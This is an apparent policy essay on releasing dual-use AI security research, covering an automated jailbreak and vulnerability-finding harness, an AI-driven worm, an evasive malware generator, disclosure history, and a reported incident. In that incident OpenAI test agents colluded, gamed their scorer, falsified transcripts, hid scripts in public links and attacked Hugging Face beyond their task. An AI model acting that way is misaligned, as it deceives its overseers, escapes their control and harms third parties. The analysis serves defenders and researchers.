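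According to the digest, the developers also tested freezing one part of the design while the search changed the rest. Freezing the prompts lowered the final score by 32.5 points, freezing the tools by 12.4, and freezing the structure of the group by 7.9. For tasks like these, the prompts may be more valuable than the coordination code, which complicates any plan to publish a swarm's prompts and withhold its code.

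AgentFlow has also worked on real targets. Using Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, it found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, and Google accepted all ten through its reward programme. Riegler and colleagues point out that this search occupied 192 high-end processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours, so it is weak evidence of what someone can do on a laptop. But most of that processor time presumably went into finding a good harness, and a person who downloads a finished one does not have to repeat that work.

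The fourfold spread is a poor estimate of what a download would add, because few attackers start from a bad harness. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists 11 harnesses running on versions of Claude Opus 4, with scores ranging only from 60.9% to 84.3%. The lowest score belongs to Claude Code, which anyone can buy. Other comparisons of popular harnesses found smaller gaps. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, three open-source harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points on the same model, though one could use up to 40 times as much text as another per solved task. *Does your harness*, from the Belgian research institute imec, reports that every combination of three harnesses and two open models solved between 28 and 33 of 64 tasks. A newly published harness would therefore probably give only modest uplift for general computer work, though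 lower running costs could still matter to someone with little money.

Specialised harnesses might add more, though the gain seems to depend on the model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi, 2026) compared a minimal prompt with an engineered one that also included a map of how the program's parts call one another. The engineered prompt raised the severity-weighted yield of security flaws by 20% to 86% for small and mid-sized models and by 2% for a frontier model. If that pattern holds, people who cannot use the strongest models benefit most from a published harness. They include poorly funded defenders, but also attackers whom a developer has refused or banned, so an open harness partly undoes that restriction.

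The model still matters. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tested how well agents contain attacks hidden in lasting material such as reusable skills. Changing the harness around one model moved its containment score from 39.4 to 62.3, while changing the model inside one harness produced scores from 22.7 to 58.7. Both effects are large, which fits the cautious form of Riegler and colleagues' claim, that nobody can assess a system from the model's name alone.

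### The argument for an open release

Riegler and colleagues considered vetting applicants or releasing the framework in stages, and decided against both "though not without reservation". They take seriously the main argument for restricting access, that a better harness can bring out abilities that the model developer's tests never revealed, but several premises led them to release the framework openly.

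The team first argues that the framework gives little uplift to well-resourced attackers, such as state-aligned groups and organised criminals, because they could assemble the same components themselves. The paper describes those components (coordination, distinct roles and evolutionary search over a small open model), and they are widely known. The team also cites Anthropic's statement, made in June 2026 when the US government suspended access to two of the company's models, that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

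The premise is plausible for the attackers it names, but Anthropic's statement concerns what other models can do, not what a new harness adds to them. The harnesses already in circulation are better evidence for the premise. In APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of IronCurtain, an open-source framework, reports finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software with both commercial and open-weight models, and credits the harness as well as the models. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined 12 harnesses for finding flaws, including ones from Anthropic and Visa, by tracing their behaviour to source code or published instructions. An attacker who wants such a tool has better choices than one tailored to SwarmApp.

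The premise also leaves out ordinary attackers. In answering the objection that good harnesses require expertise, Riegler and colleagues accept that their own took months of design work and skills that most people lack. In their ethical statement, they call this barrier "real" for the median attacker, yet they also say that anyone able to read the paper and run a small model can already attain these capabilities. A person who needs months of expert help to rebuild the system does not already have those capabilities, and would get them by downloading it.

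In reply to the objection, they argue that restricting models won't hold back ordinary attackers for long, because scaffolds "become commodity once published" and the next user need not repeat the design work. They direct this argument at people who expect too much from model restrictions, but it applies equally to their own release, since publishing a harness spreads capability if the capability is largely in the harness.

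The team's second premise is that a gate would make outside evaluation depend on the institutions whose claims are being tested. This is a serious objection to restricting access to models, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing does by giving selected partners a security model that others cannot use. It is weaker for a harness that Simula, a research institute, wrote and controls. Simula could vet applicants itself or ask a university or a public body to do so, without giving any AI company a say. The team already plans to handle requests for the harmful responses, so it evidently considers some gatekeeping workable.

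A gate would still require time and paperwork from applicants, so the third premise has more force here. Small security teams, regulators and public buyers of AI are less likely than a large company to have the staff or connections to get through vetting, while a capable attacker can do without the download. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives way under sustained pressure would benefit from a test it can run with its own account, on its own premises. But this argument compares poor defenders only with rich attackers. A gate would also keep out poor attackers, and the paper gives no estimate of how their number or the damage they could do compares with the benefit to the hospital.

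Finally, the team argues that a gate only delays misuse and that defenders need the framework soon. To support this, an earlier version of the paper cited AISI tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert security tasks, about a month after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 68.6%. Rival models do catch up quickly, but whether a month matters depends on what defenders could do with it. For swarm-attack, there are no figures for how long a gate would delay misuse or how much defenders could do in that time.

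The best defence of the release is that the flaw-finding pipeline would probably not transfer to other programs. Its patterns and inputs fit SwarmApp, and a criminal who pointed it at an unfamiliar program might get a result closer to zero than to nine. Harnesses can carry over from one model to another. *Meta-Harness* reports that a single automatically designed harness raised scores on hard mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in its design. That doesn't show that a tool will work on a new target when people have written the answers for the old one into it.

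This defence limits the pipeline's value to defenders. They have unfamiliar programs too, so a pipeline that fails to transfer is worth little to them beyond showing how evaluations go wrong. The defence also weakens the paper's larger claim that a small model in a good harness can stand in for a restricted one. The team seems to have noticed this problem. The earlier version said that the ability behind the restricted release of Mythos was "already achievable" with far smaller models, whereas the later one confines the result to this target and calls restrictions on models necessary but insufficient.

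The team plans to run the framework on old versions of real programs whose flaws are known and already fixed, which would largely settle the question. Open release is easy to justify if the pipeline finds few of the flaws, but if it finds many, the uplift is larger than the ethical statement assumes, and by then the code may be widely copied. The earlier version of the paper already gave a public address for the framework, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and the later one promises a public repository on publication. Neither version makes release wait for the test result. Riegler and colleagues hold that whoever builds a harness should have a duty to assess what it can do, a role that current regulation does not clearly cover, and they could naturally start with their own framework.

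The jailbreaking half needs a separate judgement, which the paper does not provide. It has worked on a commercial product, and anyone can rerun the search against a new model. That makes it the more useful half both for buyers comparing chatbots and for people who want forbidden content. The target model's provider can at least see the attempts and close the account, but there is no such safeguard when attackers run the model on their own machines.

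### The responses held back

Riegler and colleagues make roughly a hundred GPT-4o responses available only on request because these are "the harmful material itself" and add nothing to the framework's value for defence. Their ethical statement does not specify who would judge requests or on what conditions.

Withholding the responses makes the results slightly harder to verify. The annotator left no record of individual decisions, so checking the 45.8% figure requires rereading the responses, which only approved researchers will be able to do. The more surprising result, the zero for Claude Sonnet 4, is easier to check because none of that model's responses met the test for withholding.

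Withholding the harmful responses also gives only limited protection, because the team published the harness that generates them. According to the earlier version of the paper, anyone with an account with the model's provider can use the harness to reproduce the responses. Keeping the originals private stops people from copying them or finding them in a search, but it won't stop a determined user while GPT-4o remains available and vulnerable.

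The paper is also inconsistent about what it withholds. According to its ethical statement, the harmful responses are reserved for researchers who ask, but according to its reproducibility note, the released attack libraries include the models' full responses. The note may refer only to the copy prepared for the paper's reviewers. Even if it does, the plan as written could still release harmful responses. The annotator never read the 223 responses that the automated judge scored below its threshold, and the authors acknowledge that some of these could be harmful. Any that are would go into the open release because nobody had marked them. One person could probably read all 223 in a few days, but would have to do so before the upload.

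## Withholding the attack code while publishing tests, detectors and logs

Riegler and colleagues plan to publish their attack software but withhold the harmful text it produced. Three other projects from 2026 instead kept all or part of the attack private and published or promised material that defenders could use: a test network, a malware detector, and the records of a real break-in by AI agents.

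### A worm that plans its own attacks

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, could use only the attacks its makers had built in, so patching the flaws it relied on stopped it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) replaced the built-in attacks with an AI agent. The agent examines each machine, looks for a weakness, writes an attack to exploit it, and installs a copy of itself that does the same. The copies work as a swarm, dividing up targets and sharing the passwords they find.

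The worm's model is free to download and small enough to run on one high-end graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with such a processor, it can run the model there, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account.

In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, the worm gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Only 44% of attempts to break into a machine succeeded, but new copies kept attacking machines that earlier copies had failed to break into. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. A traditional worm spreads much faster because it doesn't need hundreds of queries to a language model for each target.

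The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted flaw, none ran antivirus or other active defences, and each could reach all the others. The 61.8% therefore measures how well the agent exploits flaws that are certain to exist, and is little guide to how far it would get in a defended company. The main runs also used a shared pool of processors for the model, so the claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power rests mainly on a separate test, in which it set up its own model in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

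Some of the publicity went beyond what the experiment showed. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* warned that current defences were not ready for the threat, but the experiment could not show this because its network had no active defences. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, noted that not all experts saw a reason to panic.

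### The worm's safeguards

Guan and colleagues put their account of the dual-use risks before the paper's introduction. It covers seven measures, which protect against different things.

The team did not improve the worm's ability to hide unless the demonstration strictly required it. The worm has no instructions or tools for covering its tracks, and it doesn't encrypt its communications. This safeguard would still offer some protection if the code leaked, because a thief would have to make the worm harder to detect. It also makes the worm a less useful model of a real attack. On the lab's website, Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders look for the worm's recurring behavior, such as reusing stolen passwords across machines, but they acknowledge that a future attacker could instruct the same kind of agent to avoid detection.

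The worm ran inside virtual machines, and the team placed every barrier in the layer of software beneath them, where the worm could not reach. The barriers blocked outgoing traffic, replaced the internet with a local store of software packages, and stopped anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the lab. This design proved sensible, because the worm rewrote its own code several times after an attack had failed. For the same reason, the team did not trust the worm's own logs and checked each machine directly. Containment protects the public during the research, but it doesn't limit what readers can do with the paper afterwards.

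**University review.** Before publishing, the team sought guidance from several university offices and had to help design new procedures, because none existed for this kind of research. The paper's ethics discussion follows the standards of the field and cites the USENIX Security conference's rules as an example. But the paper doesn't name the offices, describe any change they asked for, or explain whether they could have stopped publication, so readers can't judge how strict the review was.

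**Notice to the government.** The team told several Canadian government bodies about the threat and asked how to publish without helping attackers. Coordinated disclosure to a manufacturer would have made little sense because the worm exploits bad passwords, careless settings and flaws that are already public. A government can secure its own networks and warn others, but it has no patch to issue. Part of the funding came from a grant in partnership with Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, so the government was not a complete outsider.

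The public paper by Guan and colleagues omits the model's name, most of the agent's tools and much of its decision process. For each detail, they weighed the risk of misuse against other researchers' need to understand the threat. They attribute the worm's success mainly to its harness, so they withheld the part they consider most important.

Even so, the paper describes the stages of an attack, the general layout of the agent's memory and the ways in which copies cooperate. Attackers also learn from it that a free model from 2025 is good enough. That may be the most useful fact in the paper, and the team could not remove it without leaving out the result. Withholding the model's name probably achieves little, because an attacker could try the best open models that fit on one processor. The team thinks that similar work is likely under way elsewhere, including among criminals and state hackers.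 That is a good reason to warn defenders, but it also means the redactions may not delay attackers for long.

The team promised to release the 33-machine test network and document its containment methods "upon publication", and the paper was still under peer review when the preprint appeared. Other researchers could use the network to compare attacking agents or practise containing them, but not to find out whether a defence stops this worm. To test that, a group would have to apply for the code or build its own worm, with whatever containment it could arrange. If several groups built their own, withholding the code would have increased the number of worms.

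**Vetted access.** Only the research team can currently use the code, the agent's settings and the experimental data. Under the plan, qualified researchers would apply through the university, for defensive work only, and sign a usage agreement. In June 2026, iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university had established this process, while the lab's own page described it as still in development. The lab is the better authority on its own arrangements. No published account appears to show the process in operation since then, or to name anyone who has received the code.

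Until gated access begins, the worm's code is unpublished. The team has not explained publicly what makes a researcher "qualified" or who will decide. The same questions have caused problems for gated access in biology. The University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* reported in September 2026 that Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the worm project, believes security improves when people share information about threats and researchers can probe AI systems before attackers do. That argument also favours getting the worm to other defensive researchers soon.

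### An open detector and a closed attacker

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) of the Communication University of China built a malware detector and an attacking program that adapts to escape it. Luo first posted the work in August 2026, without waiting for a vetting process. Anyone can access the detector, including its design, training method and installation tools. Luo also publishes the attacking program's general architecture and statistics about its behaviour, but no working code for it.

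Luo argues that even someone who has studied the detector would need a lot of effort to evade it, because the malware would have to look normal in eight respects at once and keep doing so over longer stretches of activity. Misusing details of the attacking program, by contrast, would take little effort. Releasing the detector should therefore restrict attackers more than it helps them.

Anyone can test the first half of this argument by downloading the detector and trying to evade it. Criminals can do the same, and they won't report their successes. The policy is safest if defenders retrain the detector on their own machines and update it often, so that the public copy differs from the one attackers face.

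Luo also offers a stripped version of the software that generates variants of the attacking program. Outsiders can use it to study how variants evolve, but its code leaves out the disguises, payload encryption and live control channels. Luo contrasts removing these features with disabling them, because users could turn disabled features back on by changing the settings. A programmer could still write the missing parts, so the protection depends on how much of the difficulty of building the original software lay in those parts.

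Luo also keeps the raw records of attack runs private and publishes only summary statistics from them. A detailed record of a successful attack can show a reader how to repeat it, so logs are not automatically a safe substitute for code. Investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face faced this problem on a much larger scale.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some faced tasks that, by mistake, had no solution, and began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that agents shared an internal store of software packages, and used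 it to post messages to one another.

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They were trying to fool the program that scored their work, and more than half of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

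The attack also left behind almost a million public shortened web links, in which the agents had stored pieces of their scripts because their access was restricted. In September, three people at Parse, a start-up whose product OpenAI agents had tried to use in June, came across some of these links. With colleagues from several other organisations, they decoded more than 80,000 scripts in about two weeks. They published a report and dataset on 25 September as Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

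The publishers had told Hugging Face four days earlier and OpenAI one day earlier. That is short notice, but Hugging Face confirmed that the scripts matched its own investigation and that it had revoked the exposed keys in July. The publishers removed all keys and passwords, personal information, and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which the company thought could still be sensitive. At its request, they also removed the names of users and their repositories.

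Swarm traces also omits the names of the link-shortening services, which would lead readers back to the originals, and everything the team had not managed to decode, which nobody had checked. This is a more careful default than Riegler and colleagues' plan, which would release responses that nobody had read.

The remaining scripts are still attack code, since the agents wrote them to run against a real company. The case for publishing them is that they were aimed mostly at one target, which has since investigated the attack and changed its keys, and that the redactions remove much of what tied them to its systems. A skilled attacker could still learn something from the general tactics they contain. Withholding the services' names gives only partial protection, because the original links had stayed online for more than two months and someone else could repeat the search.

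### What outsiders learned from public records

Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links. Other outsiders also uncovered agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described how volunteers found one site after another where agents had gathered, after a news report documented agents trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reported that the nonprofit Transluce had connected AI agents to three more hacking campaigns. Transluce attributed two of them to OpenAI's agents, including one against an Australian government website. These discoveries told the owners of real websites what had happened to their sites, which an attack simulator could not have done.

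Defenders who weren't affected mainly need to know whether another swarm would behave similarly. Fetterman (2026) examined this question for Cisco Talos, a security research group, in *The Great Escape*. The public records show how the agents divided work, kept improving their scripts and adapted when blocked. Fetterman suggests that three behaviors may carry over to purpose-built attack frameworks such as ARTEX. Agents store results where they can find them again, act in bursts with pauses while the model reasons, and label their work in ways that can reveal who is doing what. Defenders could search their own records for all three.

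Fetterman acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Criminals who run swarms mostly use their own servers, which removes some of the traces that made OpenAI's agents visible. Fetterman also calls the activity "fully traceable through public records", which is too strong for the July break-in. The main message board was inside OpenAI's systems, and Wijk and colleagues could study it only because the company gave them access.

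### Whether real records can replace a simulator

Records of a real swarm avoid two weaknesses of the fraud simulators. The computers and companies were real, so the records don't depend on simulated victims behaving like people. The agents also started colluding without instructions to do so.

But a recorded agent cannot react to a new defence. A security team could run its detector over the 80,000 scripts and count how many it flags, but would not learn what the agents would have tried next if blocked. In MAFF-Bench, the fraudsters became harder to catch as they learned from each round of bans, and a recording made before the bans would have missed this. A collection of attack scripts also contains no ordinary activity, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. Defenders therefore need records of normal work as well.

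Recordings are also poor evidence of cause and effect. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. The agents it instructed often passed tasks on to others. This arrangement fits neither the centralised nor the decentralised design in MultiAgent4Collusion. A platform owner can't determine from the logs whether removing the coordinator early would have stopped the attack or whether another agent would have taken its place. A simulator that reproduced the same structure could run the attack many times with and without the removal.

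The records may also be inaccurate. The agents expected OpenAI's scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all small. Guan and colleagues could guard against this by inspecting each machine during the experiment, but an investigator who arrives weeks later has fewer ways to check.

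The METR investigation had other constraints. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so numerous and long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, apart from the removals they mark, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their findings.

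Records and simulators therefore work best together. Researchers could check whether a simulated hacking swarm shows the same bursts of activity and division of labour as the real one, then use the simulator to test defences that the real swarm never encountered. For now, this would help mainly with hacking, because the July records come from one company's agents pursuing a test score and contain no comparable evidence about swarms that befriend victims or spread political messages.

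### Checking a result when the code is closed

Closed code makes it hard for outsiders to find errors. The problem is more serious when the result is alarming, because governments and companies may spend money in response. The three projects differ in how much outsiders can check.

| Project | Open, or promised | Held back | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Redacted paper; test network promised | Code, model's name, experimental data | The design and arithmetic of the study, but not the worm's performance |
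| Whetstones | Detector, its models and evaluation data; stripped attack generator | Working attack code, raw attack records | False alarms on the outsider's own machines, but not the detector's success against the original attacker |
| Swarm traces | More than 80,000 redacted scripts | Keys, personal data, infrastructure details, undecoded material | What the published scripts were written to do, but not whether the collection is complete |

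Readers of the worm paper can catch some mistakes without the code. For example, the paper states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network on average, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm identified, gives 73.8%. The slip is small and doesn't affect the 61.8% figure.

How much of the work the model did is more important. Riegler and colleagues published a breakdown for swarm-attack, but the worm is harder to judge. Its harness includes ready-made tools for installing copies and a library of attack advice that it shows the model when relevant. Guan and colleagues withheld most of this material, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the advice matched the flaws the team had planted. If the match was close, the worm would probably do worse on an unfamiliar network.

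The team tested three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is good evidence that the worm can use new information, but the harness supplied published material about those flaws, so the test doesn't show how the worm would perform without it.

Guan and colleagues give two main answers to the objection. They say the paper retains enough detail to validate its claims and guide defensive research, and they expect vetted researchers to reproduce the results with the real code. The first answer is only partly convincing, because they removed details that would settle how much the model contributed. The second would meet the objection for most purposes, but only once researchers can get the code. They also want the field to agree on common rules for redaction and access, so that each group doesn't have to invent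 its own.

Luo supports the claimed strength of the attacking program with tests against existing security software, including Microsoft Defender, instead of publishing attack code that others can run. Using other people's products prevents Luo from choosing a conveniently weak detector for comparison. Readers still have to trust Luo's report of what the products detected, because only Luo can run the program.

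The Swarm traces team is in a stronger position because Hugging Face confirmed that the scripts matched its own evidence of the attack. No victim can provide similar confirmation for the worm, but an independent laboratory could run it on the test network and publish the results, including how it performed on machines that Guan and colleagues had not set up. Guan and colleagues would have to share their code with only one other group, and could do so before the wider vetting process is ready.

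## Exploits and hacking tools: what decades of disclosure show

Since the 1990s, security researchers have argued about the kind of choice the worm's makers faced, first over publishing individual software flaws and later over publishing the tools that exploit them. They have data on what vendors and attackers did after publication, which the newer debate about agent swarms lacks.

### Publication as a threat

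Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a flaw, sometimes with code that exploits it, whether or not a fix exists. Bruce Schneier made the best-known case for it in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). A flaw mostly harms the people who use a program, so the company that sells it has little reason to pay for a fix and tends to treat the flaw as a publicity problem. In Schneier's account, companies ignored private reports, sometimes threatened the researchers who sent them, and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. Companies began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers published the full details.

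Vendors objected to full disclosure. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" and asked researchers to stop arming hackers, as Schneier recounted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Coordinated disclosure grew out of this dispute. Schneier approved of giving vendors time to fix flaws before publication, but thought this would work only as long as researchers could still threaten full disclosure.

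CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gave vendors 45 days to fix a flaw before disclosure, with extensions for difficult repairs, according to Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives them 90. If a fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. If none arrives, it publishes at the deadline, unless the vendor has committed to a fix within the next 14 days. The details of a flaw fixed in that grace period become public no later than 120 days after the report. Vendors get seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

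Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade before adopting a deadline, according to Google Project Zero's policy (2019, updated 2025). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 with no patch available. These figures have no comparison group, and vendors might have sped up anyway as automatic updates spread. Google Project Zero also accepts that some vendors handle its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so its deadline may have delayed fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

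In July 2025 the team added an early warning that names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the change, explained that a chip maker may finish a fix long before the phone makers who depend on it pass it on to their customers. With the early warning, those companies know to ask about the fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed three flaws reported to Apple four days earlier. Google has its own stake in these disclosures. One objection in the discussion at Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) was that the company gains when customers lose confidence in its competitors, though about half of the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products.

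### Rescorla's doubt

Both camps assumed that finding flaws does some good. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), questioned this with a short calculation.

Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it too and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins C_public. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw, with probability p. In that case the attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at cost C_private, before the flaw becomes public and the usual break-ins follow. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

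p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public.

This condition is hard to meet. If secret exploitation does a quarter as much harm as public exploitation, p has to exceed 80%. Rescorla expected secret exploitation to do fairly little harm, because attackers who use a flaw widely tend to expose it, perhaps within a month.

He then tried to estimate p from a public database of flaws. If researchers were using up a program's supply of flaws, discoveries should have become rarer as the program aged, and any given flaw would have a good chance of being found twice. He saw little sign of this. The most favourable reading of the data gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, but he could not rule out a supply so large that finding flaws did not noticeably reduce it. Even if somebody eventually rediscovers every flaw, later harm counts for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, secret exploitation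 would have to add at least 12% to the total harm for disclosure to be worthwhile. At a rate of 12%, it would have to add about 50%.

Ozment answered with evidence that different people independently find the same flaws. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. In one case, the second report came nine days after the first. Under Rescorla's formula, a rate of 7.7% would justify disclosure only if secret exploitation did 12 times as much harm as public exploitation. But that rate is a minimum, because it counts only people who reported to Microsoft before the patch came out, which usually took months. Ozment also found signs that researchers were depleting the flaws in OpenBSD, a carefully maintained operating system, though his later work with more data showed this happening more slowly.

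Rescorla left out the pressure on vendors that Schneier cared about, because he knew of no good data on it. He also limited his conclusion to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. His argument would therefore apply to a simulator that produces another variation on a known scam, but not to one that reveals a new form of collusion.

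### What vendors and attackers did

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two co-authors studied flaws from 2001 to 2003 and estimated that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The result depends on statistical adjustment. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, re-plotted the records and found that an unadjusted survival curve contradicts the popular belief that publicity brings faster patches. That curve may mislead, since researchers may be quicker to publish minor flaws, which vendors are slower to fix. Still, the size of the effect is less certain than its frequent citation suggests.

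Attackers respond to publication as well. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang explain why it is hard to predict whether attacks will rise or fall. In their model, an attacker weighs the cost of obtaining exploit code against the expected gain, which is proportional to n(1 − θ), where n is the share of machines with the flaw and θ is the share of those that have the patch. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw and lowers the cost of exploit code, but it also leads users to protect themselves. A patch raises θ, but attackers can study it to find the flaw.

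To measure the net effect, the team used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic, so almost anything that reaches them is an attack. They counted attacks on 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The table shows the estimated change in attacks per machine per day, calculated both by comparing averages and by a regression that controls for fixed differences between flaws.

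| Event | Comparison of averages | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patching a flaw that was already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Publishing a secret flaw together with its patch | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Publication brings attacks under both methods, but the results differ on whether a patch for a known flaw reduces them. A third model, which also tracks the passage of time, supports a reduction, but its numbers can't be taken literally. It predicts about 35 attacks a day on a machine a year after an unpatched flaw becomes public, while the observed averages for secret, published and patched flaws over the whole study were all below one. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The delay before the first attack averaged 40 days when a flaw appeared without a patch and 16 days when the two appeared together. This difference is the clearest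 clue to the mechanism, and Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learned how to exploit the flaw from the patch itself.

Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) later compared full and limited disclosure using records of attacks on real organisations. It found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more targets, but the total number of attacks did not change. Full disclosure also did more harm when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders.

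Some companies buy flaws from researchers, inform the vendor, and protect their own customers in the meantime. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used two years of alert data and found that this route delayed exploitation and reduced its volume, but did not make a flaw less likely to be exploited. The journal version also reports a lower risk of exploitation. Both versions support telling a limited group first. But flaws were not assigned to routes at random, and researchers who sell flaws may find different ones from researchers who publish them.

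Publishing exploit code matters separately from publishing a description of the flaw. Two security research firms, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, tracked how fast attackers exploited flaws and how fast organisations patched them. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that attackers were ahead in about nine of 15 months and defenders in six, and that the timing of exploit code could favour either side. Some organisations were exposed even when a patch came out before the exploit, because they didn't or couldn't install it in time.

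This work favours coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline over both extremes. It gives weaker support for publishing working attack code. Google Project Zero defends releasing sample exploits by arguing that they cover one link in a longer chain, so an attacker still has substantial work to do. It concedes that publishing a complete chain would be different.

### Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike

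Complete tools remove that remaining work. Rescorla cites earlier research by Hilary Browne and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions when attackers had only a description of a flaw, and a dramatic rise once tools to exploit it appeared.

Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore first released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made exploits. The user picks one, names a target, and chooses what to run there after the break-in. Administrators can use it to prove that a machine is vulnerable or that a patch works, and it became a standard teaching tool. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* notes that Metasploit also greatly reduced the skill needed to turn a published flaw into an attack. The research firm supports full disclosure because vendors would otherwise hide their flaws, but it thinks other supporters should admit that disclosure helps unskilled attackers.

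Mimikatz is the best example of both effects. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, discovered that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that an intruder could recover. Microsoft initially replied that this was not a real vulnerability, since the intruder would already have to control the machine. Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to demonstrate the problem. Microsoft later stopped keeping those passwords in readable form by default and added stronger protection in Windows 10, much as Schneier would have predicted. The tool still worked on older versions of Windows, and criminals and state hackers adopted it. NotPetya, a worm that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 2017, included a version of Mimikatz's password theft, which let it spread to fully patched machines.

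Cobalt Strike, first sold in 2012, is a commercial product for imitating a skilled intruder who stays in a network for weeks. Its maker, now called Fortra, vets buyers before selling to them, so the product is a long-running test of gated access. The vetting did not keep the tool from criminals, who removed the licence checks from stolen copies and shared the copies with each other.

Counts of attackers' use of hacking tools are rough but large. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, tracked more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious or intrusion software in 2020 and linked 1,441 of them to Cobalt Strike and 1,122 to Metasploit. Some probably belonged to authorised testers, because a server looks much the same from outside whoever runs it. That year Paul Litvak, then at the security company Intezer, searched malware samples and incident reports for traces of 129 open-source offensive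 tools. He found that attackers of every level, from petty criminals to states, had adopted many of them but tended to ignore tools that took real expertise to use.

Practitioners have argued over these findings, most loudly around 2019 and 2020. Critics said that people who released open tools were doing criminals' research and development for them, and that small organisations could never keep up with each new release. Supporters replied that attackers would otherwise write private tools, which defenders would find harder to recognise, and that nobody can train against techniques they have never seen. Both sides have a point, but the supporters' argument holds only if the attacker could have written the tool, which is true of an intelligence service but doubtful for many of the criminals in Litvak's count.

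As a compromise, Litvak proposed that developers could leave their tools awkward to use or give them odd default settings that defenders can search for. Mimikatz, for instance, forges network login tickets that last ten years by default, longer than any ordinary ticket. This approach also suits software for agent swarms. Developers could put fixed phrases or timing patterns into a simulator's default prompts and schedules. An expert would remove these markers, but the users who gain most from a ready-made tool are the least likely to know about them.

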